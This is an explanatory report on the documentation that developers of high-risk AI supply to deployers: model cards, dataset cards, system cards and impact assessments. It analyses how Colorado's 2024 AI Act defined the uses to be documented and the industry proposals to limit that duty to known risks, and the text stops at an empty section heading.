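# Developer documentation for high-risk AI: intended uses, known harmful uses and the dispute over how much deployers must be told

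## The documents, and three ways to define which uses they cover

Developer documentation for high-risk AI is the written information an AI system's maker gives to the organisations that use it. It covers what the system is for, what data went into it, how well it works and for which people, and what it should not be used for. The *developer* is whoever builds, sells or substantially modifies the system. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it on people, such as an employer, a lender or a hospital. A system is *high-risk* when it makes or substantially affects *consequential decisions*, which are decisions about a person's access to work, credit, housing, insurance, education, health care or public services.

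Researchers and technology companies developed the main forms of this documentation from 2018 onwards as voluntary good practice. Lawmakers have since begun to require it, as Colorado did in a 2024 act, so the uses of a system that a developer must write about now need an exact definition, which was not necessary when the documentation was voluntary.

### What each side cannot see

Suppose a company builds a model to predict whether a borrower will fall behind on a car loan. It trains the model on records of past car loans and sells the scores to car lenders. A landlord gets the scores through a reseller and uses them to screen tenants. The landlord has never seen the loan records and cannot tell from a score whether anyone tested the model on people who don't own a car, or whether people who miss car payments also miss rent.

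*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) argues that a model will probably do badly where the setting it is used in does not match its training and testing data. One of its examples is a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong for as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. A buyer who tested one on a mostly white and male office would not have noticed the problem. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) observes that errors of this kind came to light only after the models were in use and the people harmed by them spoke up.

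The developer, for its part, knows the data and the tests, but not the landlord's cut-off score, who applies for his flats, or whether anyone looks at the file of an applicant with a low score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* acknowledges that the company's assessment of harmful content does not account for the context of use, which largely determines whether content does harm. People who compile datasets are even further removed from the final use. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, designed their template for dataset documentation on the assumption that the people filling it in will not know all the models and systems that later use the data.

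Neither side can therefore judge the system alone. To analyse the system in its own setting (a *deployer impact assessment*), a deployer needs information from the developer, and there are four usual places to look for it.

### Four documents

The model card and the datasheet are the oldest of the four documents in their present form. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages that accompanies a trained model. Their outline has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are whatever may change the model's performance, such as the age or skin type of the people photographed, the camera, or the light. The card is meant to get developers to break down their test results by these factors,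 singly and in combination, instead of giving one average.

A deployer can learn from a good model card how often the model errs and for which groups of people. As a demonstration, Mitchell and colleagues wrote a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Their second card covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The program's first version performed poorly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a deployer has to check that the card matches the version it is running.

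The intended-use section has three entries: primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. The out-of-scope entry was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. The smile detector's card, for instance, rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged the faces, not what the people pictured felt. A more recent template, in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), has the developer list potential misuse under the same entry.

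Mitchell and colleagues, who invented model cards, acknowledged two weaknesses in them. Training data may be proprietary, in which case Mitchell and colleagues accept only basic details on how groups are distributed in it. A card's value also depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format tightly enough to prevent misleading results, intended or not.

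Dataset documentation fills the first of these gaps. Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet for a dataset is a list of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Under "uses", the compilers state which tasks the dataset has already served, which others it could serve, which it should not be used for, and whether anything in its make-up could lead to unfair treatment. The researchers added this group late. When they tested their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On the advice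 of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) later developed a shorter format at Google, described in *Data Cards*. They worked with 12 teams on 22 cards and arrived at a template that covers 31 aspects of a dataset. This report uses the term *dataset card* for both formats. Participants in their studies cared as much about "known unknowns" as about known facts. For example, they wanted to know whether a blank meant that the company was withholding the answer or that nobody knew it.

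The landlord can learn from the dataset card that every person in the records had taken out a car loan. The model card might not mention this. If the developer tested the model on a held-back part of the same loan records, the accuracy figures can be excellent without measuring how well the model works for tenants.

System cards address a different shortcoming. Deployers usually buy a product in which one or more models feed into filters, rules and human review, rather than a model alone. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of image classifiers that all predict what is in a picture but can be used either to flag harmful content or to recommend posts. A model card for the classifier would be much the same in both cases, but the consequences for users differ a great deal. The accompanying paper by Procope, Cheema and colleagues,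 *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, lists what a system card contains: a diagram of the components and how they interact, links to the model cards, a summary of how the whole system performs (including the parts that are not AI), and a walkthrough that follows one example input through the system. Meta's pilot card described how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed, and Meta (2023) later published 22 cards for Facebook and Instagram.

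OpenAI adopted the name "system card" but changed the contents. Its card for GPT-4, the language model, is mainly a safety report. More than 50 outside experts probed the model. The card lists twelve areas of risk that OpenAI explored, from false statements to cybersecurity, and compares an early version of the model with the released one. "System" here includes usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator, also describes safeguards outside the model, such as ChatGPT's refusal to write certain image prompts. Amazon's cloud business took a third approach. AWS (2022) launched "AI Service Cards" for business customers, with intended use cases, limitations and advice on deployment. The first cards covered face matching, reading identity documents and transcribing speech.

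System cards therefore vary more in content than their shared name suggests. The better ones all describe the steps around the model. If the car-loan product sends borderline cases to a human underwriter, its system card would include that step. The landlord, who receives only the score, would then learn that he has bought the system without one of its safeguards.

The last document, the *predeployment impact assessment*, is the developer's written analysis, before release, of whom the system could harm and how. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) shows the usual fields. For each intended use, the product team describes who will use the system, for what task and where, then lists the stakeholders and the benefits and harms each may expect. Other fields cover restricted uses, unsupported uses, known limitations, predictable failures and misuse. A checklist of "sensitive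 uses" begins with effects on access to credit, education, employment, health care, housing, insurance and social welfare, which nearly matches the definition of a consequential decision. The team revises the assessment at least once a year and whenever it adds an intended use.

This produces a kind of reasoning that is rare in the other documents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* gives the example of a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, so that the hospital can allocate beds. Low-income patients may have a record of short stays because they could not afford longer ones. A model that learns from this record would predict short stays for them again, and they could lose access to a bed. Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because its predictions may well be correct.

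There is less agreement on how far such an assessment should reach. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), guidance from two international standards bodies, has headings for intended uses, unintended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Sherman and Eisenberg (2024), in *AI Risk Profiles*, go further and ask for the adverse outcomes of any use. They think model cards are a poor fit for multi-purpose systems, where unplanned uses are a main worry. They based their five profiles of well-known AI products only on public information, so they could include facts that would embarrass the vendor but lacked whatever the vendor's staff knew. Deployers often lack that inside knowledge too. Microsoft's template, for example, is an internal working paper that colleagues review and sign, and the customer may never see the completed version.

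### Intended, reasonably foreseeable and known harmful uses

All four documents have a place to list uses, and the developer has to decide which ones to include. There are three definitions of which uses belong there.

An *intended use* is one for which the developer designed, marketed or contracted the system. Under this definition, pitching a system to landlords for tenant screening makes that an intended use. The pitch alone would not be enough under Microsoft's narrower template, which counts only what the team is "designing and testing for".

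A *reasonably foreseeable use* is one that a careful developer would expect, even if the developer doesn't want it and hasn't seen it happen. Microsoft's guide places such uses under "unsupported uses" and gives the example of using a handwriting-recognition program to check whether a signature is genuine. Nobody designed or tested the program for this, but a developer could expect that a bank clerk, for example, might try it.

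A *known harmful use* is one that the developer knows causes harm. It can be a misuse or an intended use. For example, a lender that follows the car-loan model's manual exactly may still turn away good borrowers from one ethnic group. Once the developer knows this, that intended use is also a known harmful use.

The car-loan model shows how the definitions come apart:

| What happens | Intended? | Reasonably foreseeable? | Known harmful? |
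|---|---|---|---|
| A car lender scores loan applicants | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer knows of harm |
| A landlord screens tenants, and the developer has heard nothing of it | No | Very likely, since landlords commonly check credit | No |
| The same, after a tenants' group has sent the developer evidence of wrongful rejections | No | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's sales staff offer the scores to landlords | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer knows of harm |
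| A dating site ranks its members by score | No | Open to argument | No |

The second row is the difficult one. The landlord does the same thing as in the third row and harms his applicants just as much, but a developer that documents only intended and known harmful uses would have nothing to write about tenants. Its card would cover car loans and not mention housing, so the landlord could not tell whether the model is unsuitable for tenants or the developer never considered them.

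The original model card covered all three kinds of use without separating them. Mitchell and colleagues describe intended uses as those "envisioned during development" and out-of-scope uses as related contexts that users "could try". Under ethical considerations, they also ask about known uses that are "especially fraught". This overlap did no harm in a voluntary document. Gebru and colleagues note that dataset creators cannot, in general, anticipate every possible use or misuse of a dataset, and any of the definitions has to allow for this.

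### Actual knowledge and what a developer should have known

The definitions rely on two standards of knowledge. *Actual knowledge* is what the developer's staff had seen, read or measured by a given date. Evidence of it comes from complaints, support tickets, test results and emails. Deciding whether a developer *should have known* something requires judging whether a careful developer in the same position would have known it. The answer can be yes even if nobody in the company had thought about it.

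American product liability law, which decides when a manufacturer pays for injuries from its goods, has long used the second standard. According to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, the California Supreme Court at first limited liability to products unsafe for their "intended use", whereas the influential 1998 restatement of the law uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable uses". For example, no manufacturer intends its cars to crash, but crashes are foreseeable, and the commentary to the New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025) concludes that the manufacturer must consider them in its design. Under the same instruction, an injured person must show that the use and its risk were foreseeable, but need not show that anyone could have foreseen the particular injury.

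*When Must Manufacturers Anticipate Product Misuse?*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the standard does not require manufacturers to guard against every conceivable use. The New Mexico commentary cites a case in which someone had used a strap for holding down tyres to tie luggage to a roof rack. That use was so remote that the question should not go to a jury. For uses less clear-cut than the crash or the strap, a developer often cannot be sure beforehand whether the standard covers them. A company can more easily check its own files for actual knowledge, at least if it has settled whose knowledge counts, since an engineer may not know what a colleague on the support desk has been hearing for months.

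A known harmful use also requires knowledge of both the use and the harm. If a landlord asks the support desk how to upload rental applications, the developer gains actual knowledge that someone screens tenants with its model. It still has no actual knowledge of harm, and may never have any unless an applicant complains or someone at the company tests the model on renters. A careful developer might suspect the harm as soon as it reads the landlord's question.

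## Colorado's 2024 Act: the broad duty

In 2024 Colorado's legislature required developers to document the foreseeable uses of a high-risk system, including unintended ones. The duty is in § 6-1-1702 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, or SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), describes it as the first law in the United States to regulate high-risk AI comprehensively. The legislature repealed the Act before it took effect, so no developer ever had to comply with it.

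The Act covered any developer doing business in Colorado, however small. A system was high-risk if, "when deployed", its output helped with a consequential decision and could change the outcome, so its status depended on what the deployer did with it. For example, a company might sell a program that grades the style of marketing copy. If an employer used it to rank job applicants by their cover letters, the program would become a high-risk system, even if its maker had never considered that use.

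Under the Act, a company that built a hiring tool and used it only on its own applicants did not have to write the documentation. Insurers and developers already subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms counted as compliant. Banks also counted as compliant if their regulators examined them under equivalent standards, but that exemption did not mention the companies that sell banks their credit models.

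### What the developer had to supply

The list began with a "general statement" of the system's "reasonably foreseeable uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses". For the car-loan model, the statement would have covered car lending and very probably tenant screening.

The developer also had to disclose the system's purpose, its intended benefits and uses, and "high-level summaries" of the type of data used to train it. A single line stating that the model was trained on car-loan repayment records might have been enough, far less than a full dataset card contains. The disclosure also had to cover known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, age or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. Rice and colleagues read the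 definition as covering both deliberate discrimination and practices that appear neutral but harm one group more than others.

Further items dealt with testing and control. The developer had to describe:

- how it had evaluated the system, before supplying it, for performance and for mitigation of discrimination
- how it governed the training data, including its checks on the suitability of sources and on possible biases
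- the intended outputs
- the measures it had taken against discrimination risks
- how a person should use the system, not use it, and monitor it in consequential decisions.

The evaluation item covers how the developer tested the system but does not mention the results, so a developer could have described its procedure accurately without giving the error rates for each group that a good model card includes.

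Two catch-all items might have filled such gaps. One covered whatever else a deployer reasonably needed to understand the outputs and monitor the system for discrimination. The other covered "all other information necessary" for the deployer to meet its own duties under § 6-1-1703.

A separate subsection required the developer, "to the extent feasible", to supply what a deployer needed for its impact assessment, "through artifacts such as model cards, dataset cards, or other impact assessments". The words "such as" left the format open, so a system card would also have qualified. The developer did not have to carry out its own predeployment impact assessment. It is unclear how much "feasible" excused. A developer that had kept no records of its training data could have argued that supplying them was not feasible, but the catch-all item on the deployer's duties had no such qualification.

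### How the documents fed the deployer's assessment

The Colorado General Assembly required most deployers to complete an impact assessment when they deployed a high-risk system, to repeat it at least once a year, and to do another within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. The assessment had seven fields, and the developer's documents bore on most of them:

| Field in the deployer's assessment | What the developer's documents offered | What the deployer had to add |
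|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended use cases, deployment context and benefits | Purpose, intended benefits and uses, general statement of uses | Its own use and setting |
| Known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, and steps against them | Limitations, discrimination risks from intended uses, mitigation measures | Risks from its own applicants, cut-off scores and procedures |
| Categories of input data, and the outputs | Intended outputs and help in understanding them | The data it actually fed in |
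| Data used to customise the system | Nothing | All of it |
| Metrics for performance, and known limitations | Description of the evaluation, limitations | Any tests of its own |
| Transparency measures, such as telling people that the system is in use | Background for a plain description of the system | The notices themselves |
| Monitoring and safeguards after deployment | Instructions for use and monitoring | Its own staff and procedures |

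The field on discrimination risks mattered most, and there the developer's and deployer's duties did not fully match. The deployer had to analyse the risks of its own deployment, while the developer had to disclose discrimination risks arising from *intended* uses. If a system was intended for car lending, a car lender could start from the developer's list, but a landlord using the same system would have received a list about car lending.

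A deployer with poor documentation could also lawfully have produced a poor assessment, because the Act required each field only "to the extent reasonably known by or available to the deployer". After a substantial modification, the deployer also had to state in the assessment how closely its use had matched the developer's intended uses. Those statements might have revealed that many landlords were screening tenants with a score intended for car loans. The attorney general could demand the assessments, but deployers had no duty to send them to the developer, who could have used them to improve the next version of the card.

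Small deployers relied on the developer even more. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the impact assessment, the risk-management programme and the public website statement if it did not train the system on its own data and kept to the disclosed intended uses. It also had to give consumers any sufficiently similar impact assessment it had received from the developer. The developer's assessment, if there was one, would then have been the only one available to the people affected. The provision does not make clear whether a small deployer kept the exemption if the developer had supplied no assessment.

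This exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to the "intended uses" that the developer discloses in the general statement, but the signed Act no longer required that statement to list intended uses and instead required foreseeable ones. A landlord with ten employees who found tenant screening listed in the statement could not have been sure whether he was exempt.

### Foreseeable uses, but only known harmful ones

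The developer's general statement had to list foreseeable uses, but it had to list harmful or inappropriate uses only if the developer actually knew of them. A developer that expected tenant screening and had no evidence of harm would have had to list it as a use but not as a harmful one, and a landlord could easily have mistaken that entry for approval.

A summary by IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, blurs this distinction by leaving out the first "uses", so that the phrase reads "reasonably foreseeable and known harmful or inappropriate uses". This makes it seem that developers also had to predict harmful uses, which is a much heavier duty than the one in the Act.

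Other provisions covered different uses. Developers owed consumers reasonable care against known or foreseeable discrimination risks, but only those arising from "intended and contracted uses". A developer therefore had to mention tenant screening in its documents, but owed tenants no duty of care under the Act unless it had intended or contracted for that use. The item on mitigation measures covered any "reasonably foreseeable deployment", which would include the landlord's, but a developer that had taken no measures would have had none to describe.

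Some of the wording favoured the landlord. The item on limitations was not confined to intended uses, so it arguably covered the lack of testing on renters. The instructions on how *not* to use the system had no knowledge standard. And since the landlord's own assessment had to cover the foreseeable risks of his deployment, he could have argued that information about renters was "necessary" under the catch-all item. A developer that wanted to write little would have cited the narrower provisions. The attorney general could have settled the point by issuing rules on the documentation.

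### Public statements, notices and the presumption of care

Developers also had to publish a statement on their website or in a public inventory of use cases. It had to summarise which types of high-risk system they offered and how they managed discrimination risks. They had to keep it accurate and update it within 90 days of a substantial modification. The Act set no deadline for updating the documents that went to deployers.

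The Act required a developer to give notice if its own continuing tests showed that a deployed system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, or if a deployer sent a credible report that it had. The developer then had at most 90 days to tell the attorney general, all known deployers and other developers of the system about known or foreseeable discrimination risks from the system's intended uses. Rice and colleagues note that this went beyond Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, the unsuccessful bill on which Colorado modelled its Act. Companies objected that developers are badly placed to discover discrimination by their customers. Rice and colleagues add that bias against one person may be hard to tell from an unlawful pattern.

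The triggers were narrow, however. If a tenants' group presented evidence of wrongful rejections, the developer might have had to change its general statement, but that evidence would not by itself have started the 90-day period, because it came from neither a deployer nor the developer's tests. The Act also did not expressly require the developer to keep testing after release. Deployers that discovered discrimination had to notify the attorney general, but not the developer.

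Developers could withhold trade secrets, information that other laws protect, and information whose disclosure would endanger their security. A deployer that withheld information from a consumer on similar grounds had to tell the consumer and give the basis. Developers had no such duty to deployers, so a deployer that found information missing from a model card might not have known whether the developer had withheld it or had never looked for it. The attorney general could demand the developer's documentation, but the state's open-records law would not have made it public.

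The Act gave developers some legal protection in return for the documentation. If the attorney general brought a case against a developer that had complied with § 6-1-1702 and any related rules, there was a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care. IAPP explains that the attorney general would then have had to prove a lack of care. This gave developers a strong reason to complete every required item, though not necessarily to write anything revealing. A developer also had a defence if it found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised risk-management framework.

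Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. The maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation, according to IAPP, and violations were counted separately for each consumer or transaction. A developer could therefore have owed $1 million if 50 people were affected. A rejected tenant could not sue under the Act but could still bring a claim under existing discrimination law, where the presumption did not apply.

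### How the duty grew in four weeks

The wider wording arrived late. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) records the bill's introduction on 10 April and the Senate's adoption of amendment L.003 on 2 May. The text of that amendment, the Colorado Senate's *Senate Floor Amendment*, replaced the whole bill. Set beside the Colorado General Assembly's introduced version and the signed Act, it shows which duties grew and which shrank:

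| Provision | Introduced, 10 April | Amendment L.003, 2 May | Signed, 17 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | Intended uses | Intended uses | Foreseeable uses; known harmful or inappropriate uses |
| High-risk system | Developed and marketed, or modified, for consequential decisions | Makes or substantially affects them when deployed | As in L.003 |
| Developer's duty of care | Known or foreseeable discrimination risks | Only those from intended and contracted uses | As in L.003 |
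| Instructions | None | How to use or monitor | How to use, not use and monitor |
| All other information the deployer needs to comply | Not required | Not required | Required |
| What developers may withhold | Trade secrets and other confidential or proprietary information | As introduced | Trade secrets, legally protected information, security risks |

The bill mentioned model cards and dataset cards from the start. The introduced version also contained separate documentation duties for general-purpose models, but L.003 left those duties out.

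Under amendment L.003, a deployer's use could make a system high-risk even if the developer had not intended that use, but the developer had to describe only intended uses. An employer that used a marketing-copy system to rank cover letters would have received documents about marketing copy. The signed Act partly closed this gap by requiring the statement to cover foreseeable uses, though the developer still had to disclose discrimination risks only for intended uses.

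The Colorado General Assembly's text of the bill still contained "intended uses" after a House committee amended it on 4 May, so the wider wording must have come from the amendments the House adopted on the floor on 7 and 8 May. LegiScan's *CO SB205* (2024) records that the House passed the bill by 41 votes to 22 on 8 May, and that the Senate repassed it with the House's changes by 28 to 7 the same day. The legislature therefore added the broadest part of the documentation duty and passed the bill in at most two days.

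The duties were to begin on 1 February 2026, but the legislature postponed them to June 2026 and then repealed the Act before they took effect. So there is no record of compliance to judge the Act by, and no court has decided how far a developer had to go in looking for "reasonably foreseeable uses".

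## The proposal to limit the duty to known risks, and the replies

In the dispute over foreseeable uses, three business associations wanted developers to document only the risks they already knew of. The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce made the request on 20 December 2024 in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). They addressed its 17 pages of draft amendments to the state's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, on which legislators sat with company representatives, consumer advocates, a union lobbyist and academics. Governor Polis had signed the 2024 Act "with reservations", according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. Companies had more than a year and a half to seek changes before it could take effect, and this was their most detailed request.

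### A limit on knowledge and a limit on uses

The associations complained that the Act expected developers to "anticipate or predict uses" of their systems. They proposed limiting the documentation to known risks of intended and contracted uses, and striking "reasonably foreseeable" throughout § 6-1-1702, the section on developers.

This proposal combines two limits that need not go together. One is about knowledge, since a developer would write only about risks it had already discovered, and the other is about uses. The car-loan model shows what each limit leaves out:

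| What the developer has seen or done | Known risks of intended uses (the associations' limit) | Known risks of any use | Known or foreseeable risks of any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its tests show more errors for one ethnic group of car-loan applicants | Must disclose | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| It never compared ethnic groups | Nothing to disclose | Nothing to disclose | Must disclose if a careful developer would expect a difference |
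| A tenants' group has sent it evidence of wrongful rejections | Nothing to disclose | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| Landlords have asked how to upload rental applications, and nobody has tested the model on renters | Nothing to disclose | Nothing to disclose | Must disclose |

The result in the third row is hard to defend. The developer knows of harm that a landlord would want to hear about, but tenant screening is not an intended use. Only the Act's separate item on known harmful uses could have required the developer to include the evidence in the documents, and the associations wanted to shorten the list that contained that item.

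Their complaint about prediction also applied to only part of the Act. They made it about the developer's duty of reasonable care, which the Colorado General Assembly's signed text already limited to intended and contracted uses. Striking "reasonably foreseeable" from that duty would have changed which risks counted but not which uses. Developers had to consider other people's uses mainly when writing the general statement and describing mitigation measures.

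Two less prominent amendments would have strengthened the knowledge limit. Under the Act, a company that altered someone else's system took on a developer's duties if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The three associations wanted those duties to apply only if the change materially increased a *known* risk. A reseller that retrained the car-loan model on new records and ran no tests could then have argued that it knew of no increase, was not a developer, and owed the landlord no documents. The associations also wanted a developer that met the statute's requirements to be treated as having used reasonable care, whereas the Act created only a presumption that the attorney general could rebut. A developer could thus have completed a shorter set of documents and been safe from any claim of carelessness.

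The associations also proposed to exempt from the law creditors subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which would include the car lender, and to extend the banks' exemption to service providers that build models for banks. Another amendment would have let the attorney general demand a developer's documents only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

The associations may not have been firmly committed to all of this. Mark Champoux presented for them on the same day, and his *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024) listed developer disclosures "beyond intended or contracted uses" among the proposals still subject to further review.

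### What the public-interest groups defended

Thirteen labour, consumer and civil rights groups had written to Colorado's policymakers that month, asking the state to keep impact assessments that test for discrimination and record a system's purpose, intended uses, data, performance and monitoring. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) published the letter, whose signatories included the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

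The letter mentions *intended* uses but does not defend the wider wording on foreseeable ones. Neither does the public interest coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, the slides that the groups showed the task force on 20 December. The groups worried more about companies deciding for themselves whether the law applied to them. They argue in the slides that people rarely know when a company has used an automated system to judge them, and that companies have good reasons to keep quiet, because such decisions are unpopular, disclosure attracts regulators, and the tool may not work. If the law lets a company judge privately whether it has anything to disclose, outsiders cannot challenge that judgement because they never learn of it.

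The coalition used this argument against a narrower definition of "substantial factor", the phrase that determined which systems the Act covered. It cited New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which employers could avoid by saying that a human made the final decision. According to the slides, researchers found that companies had almost totally ignored the law.

The argument also applies to "known", though with less force. A landlord cannot see what the developer's engineers know, so he cannot tell whether the developer left a section blank because it knew of no risks or because it hid them. But that knowledge leaves traces in emails and test files, which the attorney general could have demanded. This remedy is slow, and it would have been slower if the attorney general had first needed reasonable cause.

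### Whether developers can predict uses

The industry's case is strongest for general-purpose models, which can draft a letter or rank job applications. The Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, wrote in testimony of April 2024 that developers of such models were unlikely to be able to determine every possible task. In a letter on the same bill, BSA (2024), the software industry's association, whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, wrote more broadly that a developer generally has no insight into how another company uses a system after buying it.

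Both statements are true, but the Act did not require what they describe. "Reasonably foreseeable" has never meant "every possible", as the product-liability cases on misuse show. A developer also had far fewer uses to consider than the word "uses" suggests, because a system was high-risk only if it affected one of eight kinds of consequential decision. The maker of the car-loan model could have gone through all eight in an afternoon. Landlords and insurers commonly look at credit records, as do some employers, but university admissions officers mostly do not. The developer did not have to set out discrimination risks for unintended uses, so even a long list would have taken little work to write.

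A better objection is that nobody could have told the developer in advance when its list was complete. A use looks easier to foresee after it has caused a scandal, and penalties under the Act grew with the number of people affected. A developer might have listed dozens of unlikely uses to protect itself, and the landlord would have struggled to find the one that mattered. The attorney general could have reduced this uncertainty with rules, for example by listing the uses that makers of credit models must always consider. But the associations also proposed that the attorney general's rules should not add to the statute's requirements, which might have ruled out such a list.

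BSA made a related objection to an item in the bill that had developers explain how a person could monitor a high-risk system in use. It said deployers are "best positioned" to do this. A deployer sees the outputs, hears the complaints and knows whether its staff override the scores. That is a good reason for the deployer to do the monitoring, but a weaker one for the developer to give no instructions, since the developer knows which groups the model handled badly in tests and which changes in the input data tend to cause errors. Unless the developer tells the car lender to watch the error rate for borrowers with short credit histories, the lender may watch only the average.

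BSA's objection to discrimination notices has a similar gap. It argued that one deployer's discriminatory use does not make every other use discriminatory, so a notice would often be irrelevant to other deployers. Whether it is irrelevant depends on what caused the discrimination. Other landlords have little to learn from a landlord who set an unreasonable cut-off score, but if the training records understate how reliably one group pays, every customer has the same problem. A deployer that hears nothing from the developer will not know to check. The associations proposed that a deployer's credible report should start the 90-day period for notices only once the developer had investigated and confirmed it. This would have screened out mistaken reports, but it would also have let a slow investigation delay the warning.

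### What a "known" standard rewards

Suppose the developer of the car-loan model is deciding whether to test it on renters. If the test goes well, the company can advertise the result. If the test shows that the model wrongly rejects many good tenants, a standard that covers known risks of any use requires the company to disclose the problem, and it may lose customers. Without the test it has nothing to disclose, so a company that suspects a bad result does better not to test. A foreseeability standard removes most of the advantage of not testing, because the company would have to disclose the risk that a careful developer would expect, even if it had not run the test.

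Developers have other reasons to test. Large customers ask for results, and existing discrimination law applies whatever the documentation contains. The 2024 Act also gave a defence to developers that found and cured violations through their own testing. These incentives are weakest for uses that the developer did not intend and for which it has no large customers, and those are the uses where the knowledge limit does the most harm. Because the Act never took effect, there is no evidence from Colorado on how many developers would have avoided testing.

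A duty to disclose foreseeable risks also creates a problem. A developer that must list risks it merely suspects can fill a page with standard warnings, and the deployer cannot tell which ones rest on measurements. A legislature could avoid both problems by requiring developers to disclose known risks and to describe which groups and uses they had and had not tested. A developer knows without forecasting that its system was "not tested on renters", and the landlord would have learned most of what he needed from that disclosure. The 2024 Act's document list came close to this with an item on how the developer had evaluated the system. The associations' wish to shorten that list, which they described as clearing away "vague, arguably redundant requirements", is therefore at least as important as their attack on the word "foreseeable".

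Product-liability law applies its foreseeability standard to warnings as well. Under § 2(c) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks of harm and their omission leaves it not reasonably safe. The official commentary adds that sellers are responsible for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed. A manufacturer that never tests its ladders under load cannot defend itself by saying it did not know how much weight would break them. The associations' limit would have held the developer of a hiring tool to a lower standard.

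The comparison with product liability has limits. Product liability mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and being refused a flat is neither. Courts have also disagreed on whether software is a product at all. An injured person has to show that the missing warning contributed to the injury, whereas Colorado's attorney general could have sought penalties for an omission from the documentation without showing that it had harmed anyone. The restatement is still good evidence that companies can work with a duty to warn of foreseeable risks, but it gives less support to the penalties that Colorado attached to its duty. The associations could have asked the legislature to lower those penalties without changing the standard of knowledge.

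### Dataset cards and trade secrets

The three associations wanted to strike the Act's only mention of dataset cards, because the "suggestion" that developers must disclose them could expose trade secrets. They also wanted developers to be able to withhold any "confidential or proprietary information", since some sensitive material falls outside the legal definition of a trade secret.

At the task force's last hearing, on 31 January 2025, small-business and technology representatives repeated the warning, citing competitors and foreign adversaries. The newsletter Byte Back reports that they pointed to China's progress with the DeepSeek models. Public-interest members replied that the Act called for only enough transparency to show that a company was complying with the law and not discriminating.

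Some datasets involve real trade secrets. A complete dataset card can list the companies that supplied the records, the rules for cleaning them and the labelling instructions, and a rival could save a lot of money by copying these. But the Act asked only for summaries of the data and already let developers withhold trade secrets, so striking the mention of dataset cards would have done almost nothing more to protect secrets. It would also have removed the statute's only indication that a deployer's impact assessment might need detailed information about data.

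A summary can also be useful without revealing much. "Repayment records of car-loan customers in four states, 2016 to 2022, with no rental payments" would help the landlord greatly but would be of little use to a competitor. The developer could leave out the supplier's name and the cleaning rules. A summary works less well for questions about bias, because the deployer may need to know how many borrowers from each group the records include and how the developer defined a missed payment. A developer might reasonably regard that definition as valuable.

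The public interest coalition objected most strongly to "confidential or proprietary", since a company could apply the label to whatever it liked. The bill as introduced had contained those words, and the groups had accepted an exemption for trade secrets as a compromise. They warned that if the legislature reopened the point, they would press for no exemption at all. They also argued that vendors routinely give prospective customers the kind of information the groups wanted in consumer notices, such as what a tool measures and how. The slides give no examples, and vendors might share such details only under a confidentiality agreement. But the Act required developers to give their documents to deployers, not to the public, so similar agreements could have covered those documents too.

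The associations' draft went further than the Act on one point, because it would have required a developer that withheld information to tell the "relevant entity" and give a reason.

### A risk assessment without the data behind it

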